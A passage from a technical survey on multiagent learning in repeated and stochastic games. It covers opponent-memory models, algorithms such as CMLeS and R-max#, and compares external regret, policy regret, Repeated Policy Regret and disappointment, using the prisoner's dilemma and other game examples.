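Munoz de Cote and Jennings show how much an agent can gain from such a model. In their zero-sum game, each player plays 1 or 2. The agent wins 2 points if the moves differ, loses 1 if both play 1 and loses 2 if both play 2. The value of the game, which is the average she can guarantee herself per round, is 2/7 of a point. Her opponent remembers her last two moves and plays the best reply to that mixture, so he plays 1 only if both were 1. If she repeats the sequence 1, 1, 2, their moves always differ and she wins 2 points in every round.

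Automata can describe more opponents than a fixed memory can. For example, an opponent might overlook the agent's first defection, whenever it comes, but punish the second forever. An automaton with three states can describe this rule. A memory of the last K rounds cannot, because after K rounds of cooperation those rounds look the same whether or not the opponent has already overlooked a defection. An agent who tests this opponent once and sees no reaction would conclude that he always cooperates, defect again, and be punished forever.

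### What a learner can promise, and what it costs

Powers and Shoham set three requirements for a learning algorithm in a repeated game with known payoffs. Targeted optimality means that against any opponent in a chosen class, the algorithm earns nearly as much as a best response would. Compatibility means that two copies of the algorithm earn nearly as much as they would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players. Safety means that against any opponent, the algorithm earns at least close to its security value, the most it can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma the security value is 1, the score for mutual defection.

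Targeted optimality cannot hold if the class of opponents contains both the punisher and the unconditional cooperator. Powers and Shoham offer two remedies. One is to restrict the class, for example to opponents who look only at the agent's last K moves and so forget any test after K rounds. The other is to lower the target to the best average the agent can still reach after an arbitrary opening sequence of moves. An agent who has set off the punisher then meets the target by defecting forever and scoring 1 a round, although she could have scored 3 had she not set it off. This second remedy changes the standard without reducing the loss.

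Even with forgiving opponents, the guarantee requires exploration time that grows exponentially with K. An opponent might cooperate only after one particular sequence of ten moves by the agent, out of 1,024 possible sequences. Exploration can take even longer when the opponent's rule involves chance. Powers and Shoham describe an opponent who always defects after the agent defects. Once he has defected, he returns to cooperation with only a small probability δ when she cooperates. To tell him from someone who always defects, she needs a number of observations proportional to 1/δ. If δ is 0.001, she may have to cooperate about a thousand times in a row with a player who keeps defecting.

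Powers and Shoham's own algorithm, Manipulator, first tries to teach the opponent. It picks an outcome that gives both players more than their security values, such as mutual cooperation, then plays its part and punishes the opponent for departing from it. If the opponent doesn't go along, Manipulator may start exploring. It counts how the opponent responds to each recent history and computes the most profitable cycle of moves against it. If Manipulator's average falls below its security value, it switches to the strategy that guarantees that value. In tests on many kinds of game, each lasting 200,000 rounds, Manipulator had the best average in nearly every game and scored highest of all the algorithms against a copy of itself. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a simpler program called Godfather did better. It makes the same sort of offer, backed by punishment, but never explores. Powers and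 Shoham attribute its success partly to the clearer message it sends, so exploring can lose the agent influence over the opponent as well as points.

### Finding out how far back the opponent looks

CMLeS (Convergence with Model Learning and Safety) needs only an upper limit on how many rounds the opponent remembers, whereas Manipulator needs the exact number. Chakraborty and Stone introduced CMLeS in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* and gave the full analysis in *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (2013).

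CMLeS keeps a separate model of the opponent for every memory length from 0 up to the limit. The model for length 2 records how often the opponent made each move after each possible outcome of the previous two rounds. CMLeS compares each model with the next longer one. If the opponent remembers two rounds, the models for lengths 2 and 3 should agree apart from chance differences, because the third round back doesn't affect the opponent's moves. The models for lengths 1 and 2 should disagree somewhere. CMLeS picks the shortest length for which that model and every longer one differ from the next by no more than an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the data accumulate.

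In one of Chakraborty and Stone's examples, an opponent remembers one round and chooses a certain move with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7, depending on which of the four outcomes came before. A model without memory has to use a single probability for all four, and even the best one, 0.45, is off by 0.25 in two cases. By their formula, if the opponent's memory is assumed to be at most 10 rounds long, about 770 visits to each outcome are enough to identify its true length with a probability of at least 89%. That takes more than 3,000 rounds for an opponent that remembers only one.

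The comparison is useful only if the agent has tried enough different things. If she always cooperates, a tit-for-tat player does too, and so seems to have no memory. CMLeS chooses her moves with R-max, Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm for unknown Markov decision processes. R-max treats any action she has not yet tried often enough in a given state as if it led to the highest possible payoff. An untested defection therefore looks like a way to score 5 in every round, so she tries it, and either earns that much or learns more about how the opponent responds.

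This optimism is wrong against a punisher, whose rule can't be detected without defecting and so losing the chance of mutual cooperation. Chakraborty and Stone exclude punishers for that reason. Against other opponents whose memory is within the limit, CMLeS earns close to the best-response payoff with high probability. To stay safe against everyone else, it checks its average from time to time and plays its safe strategy until it has made up any shortfall. The original version lacked this check and could settle on a poor model and keep scoring below its security value. The safety guarantee is weak in the prisoner's dilemma, because a learner that has ruined a cooperative relationship and scores 1 a round still counts as safe.

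CMLeS must also recognise copies of itself. It signals by playing the same action throughout one short run of rounds, and in another run changing only its last move. A copy does the same. An opponent with a short memory and no randomness cannot, because it sees the same recent history before the last move of both runs and so must make the same last move in both. Once two copies recognise each other, they settle on an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect. Copies of Manipulator aim for cooperation instead.

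The guaranteed learning time grows in proportion to the number of histories of the opponent's true memory length, not of the upper limit. This is the main advance on earlier methods, but the other factors are very large. One is 1/ε⁷, where ε sets how close to the best response the agent must come. At ε = 0.1, this factor is ten million. Chakraborty and Stone call the number of visits required by the theory prohibitive, and in their experiments they required only 20 visits to each history.

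One test of CMLeS used a prisoner's dilemma with three players. The two others defected if the agent had defected in any of the last five rounds and otherwise cooperated. The agent had to discover that it takes exactly five cooperative rounds in a row to make them cooperate again. An agent that moved at random would meet this condition in only one round in 32. Given an upper limit of ten rounds on the memory length, CMLeS found the right length after about 2,000 rounds and played almost optimally by 20,000. When the others moved at random half the time, it needed about 30,000. An older method, which must visit all 8^10 (about a billion) possible histories of ten rounds, did much worse.

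Those numbers of rounds are practical for computer programs that play thousands of rounds a minute. A driver who meets the same commuter once a day would need more than five years to play 2,000 rounds and about 55 years to play 20,000.

### When the opponent changes his rule

CMLeS treats a history as known once the agent has visited it often enough, which is reasonable only if the opponent's rule stays the same. Suppose the opponent always defects at first. The agent learns this and starts defecting too. He then switches to tit-for-tat, but because she keeps defecting, so does he, and she sees nothing new. Both go on scoring 1 a round when they could score 3. Researchers call this effect shadowing.

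She can discover the change only by cooperating again, which is a mistake according to her model. If he still always defects, she loses 1 point by testing. If he has switched, she loses 2 points for every round she delays. Suppose that he has a 1% chance of switching in each round. If she tests every ten rounds, she makes about ten useless tests before the switch and takes about five rounds to detect it, losing around 20 points in all. If she tests every hundred rounds, she avoids most of the losses from testing but loses over 100 points to delay.

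Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016), in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, built such tests into R-max to make R-max#. It records when the agent last updated her knowledge of each action in each state. After τ rounds without an update, it erases that knowledge and again assumes the highest possible payoff, which leads her to test the action again. They prove that, with high probability, R-max# detects when the opponent switches rules and returns to near-optimal play. They assume that the opponent keeps each rule long enough for her to learn it, and that her description of the state captures everything he reacts to.

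In the main test on the prisoner's dilemma, games lasted 1,000 rounds, and a player who defected while the other cooperated scored 4. The opponent switched at random among three rules: always defect, tit-for-tat, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Another program, MDP-CL, looks for switches by comparing a recent model of the opponent with an earlier one. The table gives the average score per round for several agents.

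| Agent | 2% chance of a switch each round | 1% chance of a switch each round |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every switch at once | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| R-max# combined with MDP-CL | 2.05 | 2.09 |
| MDP-CL with random tests | 1.94 | 2.05 |
| MDP-CL without tests | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| R-max# alone | 1.69 | 1.73 |

Adding tests to MDP-CL clearly helped, but R-max# alone scored slightly less than MDP-CL without tests because it spends so many rounds checking. Fully re-examining a tit-for-tat player means trying two actions in each of four states. With two visits to each state-action pair, the setting Hernandez-Leal and colleagues found best, this takes at least 16 rounds, even when nothing has changed. Combining R-max# with MDP-CL works better because the agent can also detect a switch during ordinary play, so it can wait 90 rounds between tests instead of 55.

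The best interval τ depends on how often the opponent switches, which an agent without prior information does not know. In a bargaining game where the seller changed his pricing rule at round 100, R-max# earned 2.16 on average with τ = 100, compared with 1.79 for plain R-max, which never checks again. With τ = 60 or τ = 140 it earned less than plain R-max. Testing can also lower the score without any benefit. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues used opponents who switched between two mixtures of tit-for-tat and Pavlov, but the same play remained best after the switch. For one such pair, plain R-max scored 2.91 a round and R-max# with τ = 100 only 2.37.

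R-max# also repeats the dangerous tests along with the harmless ones. If an opponent who used to forgive defections now punishes them permanently, the next scheduled defection ends cooperation for good. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues acknowledge that erasing old knowledge may be the wrong approach when some actions are much riskier than others, and they leave the problem open.

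## The prisoner's dilemma: measuring regret when the opponent reacts

An agent can play the repeated prisoner's dilemma badly and still have no external regret, because external regret is calculated as if her opponent would have made the same moves whatever she played.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs of the previous section divided by five. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat. If the agent always cooperates, so does he, and she earns 0.6 a round. She would have earned 1 a round by defecting against those same cooperative moves, so her external regret is 0.4 a round. If she always defects, she earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in every later round. No other fixed move does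 better against the moves he then makes, so her external regret is zero.

Against any opponent, defecting earns the agent 0.4 more than cooperating when the opponent cooperates and 0.2 more when the opponent defects. Each round in which the agent cooperates therefore adds at least 0.2 to its external regret, so an algorithm with sublinear external regret, such as EXP3, must cooperate in a shrinking share of rounds. Two such algorithms end up earning 0.2 each per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each.

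### Counting the opponent's reactions

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to correct this. Write bₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) for the move the opponent makes in round t if the agent's earlier moves were a₁, …, aₜ₋₁. Her policy regret after T rounds is

P_T = max_a Σₜ u(a, bₜ(a, …, a)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁))

Policy regret differs from external regret only in the first sum, where the opponent reacts to the fixed move a instead of the moves she actually played. If he ignores her moves, the two measures are equal. Over 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 12 points and always defecting earns 4.8, so the defector's policy regret is 7.2 and the cooperator's is zero.

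No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent who reacts. To prove this, suppose the agent chooses among k buttons in each of T rounds, with losses between 0 and 1. Let y be the button she is most likely to press first, and p the probability that she does, which is at least 1/k. The opponent knows her algorithm but not her random draws. He sets every button's loss to 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, he sets every loss to 1 if she pressed y first and to 0 otherwise. Her expected loss is p(T − 1), but she would have lost nothing by pressing any other button throughout. Her policy regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/k, or about half a point per round with two buttons. Her external regret is zero because all the buttons have the same loss in each round.

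Such an opponent need not base the losses on the first move. Arora, Dekel and Tewari also describe one who runs a copy of EXP3 and sets the loss for each button equal to the probability that the copy gives it. The probabilities even out, so with three buttons the agent keeps losing about a third of a point a round. If she had pressed one button throughout, the copy would have learned to avoid it and the loss for that button would have fallen towards zero.

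### Playing in blocks

She can get a guarantee if the opponent's reaction depends only on her last m moves. She divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and plays the same move throughout each block. EXP3 picks the move for each block and treats the block's average loss as the result of a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, her last m moves are all the same, so the opponent reacts as he would if she had always played that move.

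Against tit-for-tat, playing in blocks of ten rounds reverses which move has the higher payoff. A block of cooperation averages 0.6 per round if she cooperated in the previous block and 0.54 if she defected. A block of defection averages 0.28 after cooperation and 0.2 after defection. Defecting has the higher payoff in every round when EXP3 runs on its own, but cooperating has the higher average payoff when it runs in blocks.

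If R(J) bounds the external regret of the inner algorithm over J rounds, Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that the policy regret is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the inner algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks of τ rounds each. The second covers the rounds at the start of each block when the opponent still remembers the previous one, and the third covers an unfinished last block. For EXP3, R(J) grows like √J, so the first term is of order √(Tτ) and the second is of order T/τ. These two terms balance when τ is of order T^(1/3), which gives a total of order T^(2/3).

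For two moves and m = 1, which covers tit-for-tat, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds is about 2,000 points, with blocks of ten rounds. This guarantees the agent an average of about 0.4 points per round, twice the payoff for mutual defection. Over a million rounds, the blocks have about 47 rounds and the guaranteed average rises to about 0.56.

The growth rate of T^(2/3) is nearly the best possible. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) studied an agent who loses 1 point each time she changes her action, which is the same as facing an opponent who remembers one move. They proved that with bandit feedback her regret must be of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the losses of all the actions wander up and down together, and one action's loss is always lower by a small amount ε, of order T^(−1/3).

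While she stays on one button, she sees only the random movement that both buttons share, so she cannot learn which has the lower loss. To learn that, she has to switch and see whether the loss jumps. The gap ε is so small relative to the random movement that she needs about 1/ε² switches, which is T^(2/3), to detect it. If she switches less, she cannot identify the better button and loses about εT, which is also of order T^(2/3). If she saw both buttons' losses every round, she could keep her regret to order √T even with switching costs.

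*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settled the logarithmic factor. For a fixed number of actions, the best possible regret is of order (T/log T)^(2/3), slightly less than plain blocks achieve. Gan's algorithm also uses blocks, but it switches up to four times at random moments within each one. It gives the most weight to costs just before and after a switch, when the drift shared by all actions' costs has had the least time to hide the gap between actions. The result applies to switching costs but not to every opponent with a short memory.

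### Low regret of one kind, high regret of the other

An agent can have policy regret without external regret, or the reverse, so neither measure is a stricter version of the other. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves this with a game in which a round gives a reward only if the agent's previous two moves were both 1. In such a round, playing 1 gives 0.5, while playing 0 gives 1 but means the next two rounds give nothing.

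The best plan is to play 1 every time and earn 0.5 points a round. This plan has no policy regret, but it has an external regret of 0.5 a round, because in every round playing 0 would have earned 1 point. To remove the external regret, she has to play 0 nearly every time she has just played two 1s. She can do that at most once every three rounds, so she earns at most a third of a point a round on average, and her policy regret grows in proportion to T.

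Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that a self-interested opponent is unlikely to behave like this. They call an algorithm stable if changing the last few moves it has seen barely changes its strategy. EXP3 is one example. If both players use stable algorithms with sublinear external regret, both also have sublinear policy regret. This result uses a version of policy regret that replaces only the agent's last m moves with the fixed move.

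This result is less reassuring in the prisoner's dilemma, where two EXP3 players drift into mutual defection. Neither has much policy regret in this sense, because a few rounds of cooperation would hardly have changed the other's play. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also describe the outcomes that players with no policy regret can reach, which they call policy equilibria. Mutual defection is one, and so is mutual cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, since switching to constant defection would lower a player's average payoff from 0.6 to 0.2.

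### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu and colleagues object that policy regret compares the agent only with fixed moves. A player who always repeats one move can't forgive, retaliate or alternate. For example, Munoz de Cote and Jennings's agent won 2 points every round by repeating 1, 1, 2, while the best fixed move against the same opponent loses a point a round. An agent who settled for the game value of 2/7 would have negative policy regret, even though she was missing most of the available gain.

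In Liu and colleagues' measure, Repeated Policy Regret, the comparator is a sequence of strategies, one for each round, and each strategy may react to the history of play. Let J(π, σ) be the agent's expected total over T rounds when she follows the sequence π and the others follow σ. Then

R_T = max_π′ J(π′, σ) − J(π, σ)

where π′ ranges over a permitted set of sequences. The other players keep their rules σ, but their moves change as they react to π′.

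Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. If one of them defected once and then cooperated again, she would gain 0.4 in that round and lose 0.6 in the next. Only a defection in the last round would increase her total payoff, so her Repeated Policy Regret is 0.4 however long the game lasts, while her external regret grows by 0.4 every round.

No algorithm can keep this regret sublinear unless the comparator's strategy changes slowly. If the agent guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show, and the opponent always shows the side the agent is less likely to guess, the agent is wrong at least half the time on average. A comparator that could change freely from round to round would have guessed right every time, so the agent's regret over T rounds would be at least T/2. The comparator's memory must also fade, because otherwise one unchanging rule could count the rounds played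 so far and give the right guess for each.

The opponent's memory must fade too, and it's not enough to limit it to one round. Liu and colleagues give the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma two extra moves, M1 and M2, and let him play as follows:

1. He opens with M1 or M2.
2. In round 2 he copies the agent's first move if he opened with M1, and does the opposite if he opened with M2.
3. From round 3 on, he repeats his own previous move.

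The opponent needs to remember only the last round, but each of his moves carries information about the first. If the agent is more likely to open by cooperating, he opens with M2, and otherwise with M1. Either way, he defects forever with probability at least one half. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and a lone defector gets 4, so the agent's expected payoff is at most 2.5 a round. Choosing the right opening move and repeating it throughout would have given her at least 3.

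The punisher of the previous section works the same way, since he defects again because his own last move was a defection. The block method doesn't contradict this result, because it assumes that only the agent's last m moves matter. An opponent who also reacts to his own last move can keep punishing a defection long after it has left his memory.

Liu and colleagues therefore require influence to fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probabilities that a player gives to any move after them may differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. They offer three algorithms, which need different further assumptions:

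- **Optimization oracle.** The agent has access to a procedure that can solve hard optimization problems. She then needs only a slowly changing comparator and fading memories for the comparator and the opponents. The procedure may be impossible to run in practice, because the payoff depends on products of probabilities from successive rounds and simple uphill search can get stuck.
- **One-round changes.** The agent minimizes a simpler quantity, Local Repeated Policy Regret, which adds up what she would have gained by changing her strategy in one round at a time. Since the payoff is linear in a single round's strategy, she can improve it by small steps. The theorem requires γ to be at most 1/(2(N + 2)) for N players, or 1/8 for two.
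- **Recent history as a state.** The agent treats the last M rounds as the state of a stochastic game and chooses how often each combination of history and moves should occur. Her average payoff is linear in these frequencies. The opponents must also change their strategies slowly, and in the main theorem everyone must give every move some minimum probability.

These conditions exclude much of what made the measure attractive. Strict tit-for-tat breaks the fading-memory condition, because one move by the agent changes the opponent's chance of cooperating from 1 to 0. With γ = 1/8, the agent's last move can change an opponent's chance of cooperating by at most 1/15, for example from 8/15 after cooperation to 7/15 after defection. If the agent defects, she gains at least 0.2 immediately and loses at most about 0.05 in the next round and very little later. Constant defection is therefore still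 the best play in the prisoner's dilemma against every opponent that the one-round theorem covers.

The one-round and recent-history algorithms also need to know how the opponent would have responded to every possible recent history, but an agent who meets a stranger sees only the moves the opponent actually made.

The experiments test the one-round method in the stag hunt, where two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. Each gets 1 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 0.8 and the stag hunter 0.1. A player who considers only the current round should hunt stag only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

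Liu and colleagues had both players minimize Local Repeated Policy Regret for 100,000 steps, starting from random strategies and remembering one, two or three rounds. Across 10,000 runs, the method led players more often to the better outcome, in which both hunt stag. The experiment shows that two players running this algorithm can help each other, but it didn't test how one would do against a different kind of player.

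### Disappointment

*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) starts from a simpler requirement, that a measure should rank one algorithm above another exactly when the first earns more against the same opponent. External regret fails this test, as the tit-for-tat example shows. Crandall's agent chooses among experts, ready-made strategies that may react or learn. Its disappointment is what it would have earned by following its best expert from the start, with the opponent reacting to that expert, minus what it actually earned. Crandall learned of policy regret only after his paper had been accepted. He notes that the two measures express the same idea, except that disappointment allows for complex experts.

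He also shows that no agent can guarantee low disappointment. For example, an opponent might keep cooperating after round 100 only if the agent opened with one particular sequence of 100 moves, and the agent has no way of knowing that sequence.

Crandall therefore measured how well algorithms do against opponents they are likely to meet. He tested four algorithms for choosing experts in ten two-player games against twelve opponents: four with fixed rules, four reinforcement learners and the four algorithms themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent chose among twelve experts. Four were leaders, which propose an outcome such as mutual cooperation and punish departures from it. The other eight were followers, which, for example, accept such a proposal or play a best response to the opponent's estimated behaviour.

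None of the four algorithms quickly reached low disappointment against all the opponents. EXP3 did worst against every opponent over the first 1,000 rounds, despite its regret guarantee. S usually did best. It sets a target payoff, keeps an expert that meets the target and tends to drop one that does not. Crandall's explanation is that the algorithms tried many poor experts early on, and that these frequent changes made the agent incomprehensible to opponents that might have learned to cooperate.

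His remedy is to try fewer experts. The agent estimates each expert's potential, roughly the most she can expect from it, and sets her target at the highest potential. She chooses only among experts whose potential reaches the target, and the target falls if her actual payoffs are below it. Like R-max, the method is optimistic, but it produces long stretches of consistent behaviour instead of isolated tests.

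With this change, all four algorithms had an average disappointment below 0.05 points a round after 1,000 rounds, and they still earned more than the originals after 50,000. The optimism made one of them, EEE, lose some points in the first 100 rounds against Bully, an opponent that insists on the outcome best for itself. The experts that looked most promising did badly against Bully, and EEE's target took many rounds to fall.

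Crandall then entered the improved versions of S and EEE in tournaments with six other algorithms, on 50 random games with three moves per player. Over the first 100 rounds, Godfather and a version of Manipulator that begins by playing Godfather earned the most, and the improved S was statistically tied with Godfather. By 1,000 rounds, both improved algorithms were ahead of all six others. When Crandall gave the players wrong estimates of each other's payoffs, Godfather and Manipulator lost a lot, while the improved algorithms lost little. The improved algorithms had many experts to fall back on, whereas Manipulator commits to one proposed outcome and tries its other strategies only in a fixed order.

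### Which regret to minimize

The table gives each measure per round for 20 rounds against tit-for-tat. For disappointment, the agent has two experts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

| Measure | The agent compares herself with | She always cooperates | She always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| External regret | the best fixed move against the moves he made | 0.40 | 0 |
| Policy regret | the best fixed move, with his reactions | 0 | 0.36 |
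| Repeated Policy Regret | the best slowly changing strategy, with his reactions | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Disappointment | the best expert on her list, with his reactions | 0 | 0.36 |

An agent who minimizes external regret learns to exploit the moves she has seen, which is the right aim against an opponent who ignores her. She minimizes policy regret by finding the best fixed behavior, and Repeated Policy Regret by finding the best way to react, including defecting in the last round. Her disappointment is low if she earned about as much as her best expert would have, so an agent with poor experts can have low disappointment and still earn little.

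Researchers disagree about how strict the agent's performance standard should be. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues think external regret is adequate when the opponent is also a stable learner. Liu and colleagues reply that such opponents hardly react to recent play, and that these reactions are what make repeated games interesting. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) treats policy regret as the natural benchmark for opponents who adapt. It compares the agent with one fixed policy, whose actions may depend on what the agent has observed. Crandall would give up the general guarantee and test against likely opponents.

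The prisoner's dilemma gives a strong reason to use more than the weakest regret benchmark, because an agent can meet that benchmark by always defecting. But guaranteeing that an agent meets a stronger benchmark requires tighter limits on how the opponent can behave. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) found a similar barrier in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, even with partners who are sure to cooperate with some fixed strategy.

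External regret also has the practical advantage that an agent who knows the payoffs and sees the opponent's moves can compute it while she plays. The other three measures depend on moves the opponent never made, so she can't compute them against an unknown opponent.

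## Games of several steps in which the opponent's moves are hidden

A delivery driver leaves the depot by one of several roads, and that choice determines which junctions she reaches later. How long she waits at each junction depends on drivers she never sees. She knows where she is, which way she turned and how much time she lost.

Researchers model such problems as a stochastic game played in K episodes of H steps. At each step, the agent and her opponent know the state and move at the same time. She suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and the game passes to a new state with probabilities that depend on both moves. She observes her loss and the new state, but never the opponent's move. Each player commits to a strategy at the start of an episode, and the opponent may choose his after seeing hers. Below, S is the total number of states, each belonging to one step, and A is the number of moves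 the agent has.

If the game has only one step, it is the game with three unlabelled buttons, where hiding the opponent's moves raised the regret bound only by a factor of √3. In a game of several steps, the hidden move also affects which state the agent reaches next. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that the agent cannot learn the transition probabilities even from infinitely many episodes, because she never knows which of the opponent's moves produced a transition.

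### A combination lock

External regret here compares the agent's total reward with what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the strategies the opponent actually used. A fixed strategy is one rule that covers all states and stays the same in every episode. Tian and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep this regret sublinear unless the number of episodes is at least of order 2^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

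The proof uses a game that works like a combination lock. Each step has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent has two buttons, also 0 and 1. The combination is a secret string of binary digits, one per step, that is the same in every episode. In each episode, the opponent draws a fresh random string that determines which of the two states at each step lies on the right path. An agent on the right path stays there if she presses the secret digit in state 0 or its opposite in state 1. One wrong button takes her off the path for the rest of the episode. Her chance of a reward at the end is slightly higher if she finishes on the path.

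Because the opponent's string is random, the states the agent passes through look like coin tosses whether or not she presses the right buttons. Only the final reward carries information, and it depends on the whole combination. With H steps, she is in effect playing a slot machine with 2^H arms, which is 1,024 for ten steps and more than a million for twenty. One fixed strategy is best in every episode, so her regret over K episodes is at least of order √(2^H K), or of order K while K is below 2^H.

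### Seeing the moves is not enough

If the agent saw the opponent's moves, she could open this particular lock. He has to choose moves whose effect depends on her button while she is on the right path, and moves whose effect does not once she is off it. So she could tell from his next move whether her last button was right, and find the digits one at a time.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that other opponents are just as hard to learn against when every move is visible. It also measures the agent against the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and the result holds even if that strategy must be Markov, meaning that it depends on the current state and nothing earlier. In one construction, the opponent follows one fixed rule that depends on the whole episode so far. The opponent controls the state at every second step, and so can make the game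 behave like a decision problem whose true state the agent cannot see. Some such problems take exponentially long to learn. In another construction, the opponent picks one of H Markov strategies at random in each episode and does not reveal which. The agent's regret over K episodes of H steps is then at least of order min(K, 2^H)/H.

The problem becomes easier if the opponent reveals his whole strategy after each episode. The agent can then estimate what each of her own strategies would have earned against it. Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm treats every strategy in the comparison set as a single option, estimates its result optimistically and updates the probability of choosing it as EXP3 does. Over K episodes, its regret relative to the best Markov strategy is of order √K, whatever the opponent does.

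Even this fails if the comparison set includes strategies that remember the whole episode and the opponent has many strategies to choose from. Suppose that only the last of 20 steps counts, and that the agent scores 1 if her move there matches the opponent's. He chooses each of his 20 moves at random from two options, so she is right half the time. His first 19 moves can form 524,288 different sequences, and hardly any of them occurs twice in 1,000 episodes. A strategy written afterwards can therefore use the first 19 moves to look up the last one, and it scores nearly 1,000 while she scores about 500. Her regret is large only because that strategy was written with the opponent's moves already known.

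### Competing with the game value

Tian and colleagues therefore lower the benchmark to the game value, which here is the smallest expected loss per episode that the agent can guarantee against any opponent. Let Lₖ be her expected loss in episode k, given both players' strategies, and V* the game value from that episode's starting state. Her Nash-value regret, named after the Nash equilibrium, is

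NR_K = Σₖ (Lₖ − V*)

An agent who sees the opponent's moves can do well against this benchmark. In *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent has a belief over possible games. Before each episode she draws one game from it and plays an equilibrium strategy for that game. Her expected regret is of order HS√(ABHK), up to logarithmic factors, where B is the opponent's number of moves.

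This is Thompson sampling, which lost a quarter of a point per round to an informed opponent in O'Donoghue and colleagues' two-move game. The two results are compatible because Yueh and colleagues assume an opponent who knows only the history of play, and average the regret over all the games the agent considers possible. In the two-move game, the unknown payoff r was equally likely to be 1 or −1. If r were −1, the game value would be −0.5, and an agent who lost 0.25 a round would do 0.25 better than that value. An opponent who makes the same move in both cases therefore causes no regret on average.

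Seeing the opponent's moves also changes how fast regret grows. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) studies games with one state. For any fixed payoff table, an agent who sees the opponent's moves can keep her regret against the game value to order log² T over T rounds. She plays near an estimated equilibrium and adjusts her mix of moves after each one she observes. If the opponent plays one move more often to exploit her estimation errors, these adjustments gain her enough to offset the losses from those errors. When the opponent's moves are hidden, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T, even when the game comes from a short list of games with two moves per player.

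The table shows how regret grows with K in games of several steps.

| What the agent sees | Against the best fixed strategy | Against the game value |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own results | Linear until K reaches order 2^H | K^(2/3) in 2020, √K in 2026 |
| The opponent's moves | Linear until K reaches order 2^H, up to a factor of H | √K |
| His moves, and his strategy after each episode | √K if the comparison is with Markov strategies | √K |

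The results that *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites for agents that see the opponent's moves measure regret against the game value. The paper describes sublinear external regret as well established in this setting, but Liu, Wang and Jin's constructions rule out that stronger claim in general.

### A benchmark that depends on the opponent's record

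Nash-value regret asks little of an agent who faces a weak opponent, since equal mixing has none even against someone who always plays rock. The same research group addresses this in an earlier paper, *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), with a measure called empirical Nash-value regret. It replaces the game value with the value of a game in which the opponent may use, in each state, only the strategies he actually used there during the K episodes. Working backwards from the last step, this empirical value is

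V_h(s) = min_x max_ν E[loss + V_{h+1}(next state)]

where x is the agent's mix of moves in state s at step h, ν ranges over the opponent's recorded strategies in that state, and the value after the last step is zero.

If the opponent never changes his strategy, the maximum has only one candidate, so the benchmark is the loss of a best response and the measure equals external regret. Nash-value regret still compares the agent with the game value.

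Suppose an opponent plays rock for the first half of a long match and paper for the second. The game value is 0 points a round. Always playing paper would have averaged 0.5, which is the benchmark for external regret. The empirical value is 1/3, because an agent who plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third averages 1/3 against either rock or paper. But if the opponent plays scissors even once, his record contains all three moves and the empirical value falls to 0. A single unusual episode can therefore remove most of the empirical value's advantage over the game value.

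### A small learner at every state

Tian and colleagues' algorithm is a form of V-learning, a method that other researchers had designed for programs that train against themselves. The agent keeps a separate bandit learner, similar to EXP3, for every state, along with an estimate of the loss still to come from that state. On each visit she does the following:

1. She draws a move from the state's learner, then sees her loss and the next state.
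2. She adds the loss to her estimate for the next state and gives the total to the learner as the cost of that move.
3. She moves the current state's estimate towards the same total, minus an allowance that keeps the estimate optimistic and shrinks with more visits.

The learner does not need to know the opponent's moves or the transition probabilities, because the estimate for the next state accounts for everything that happens later. The regret bound does not depend on how many moves the opponent has, which matters most when there are many opponents. Ten other players with three moves each have 59,049 joint moves, and a method that keeps an entry for every joint move has to learn about all of them.

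V-learning's estimates lag when the opponent changes because each one averages old experience. Liu, Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step game. In each of K episodes, the agent reaches the same second-step state, where she has only one move. The opponent causes no loss there until the last K^(2/3) episodes, when it causes a loss of 1 each time.

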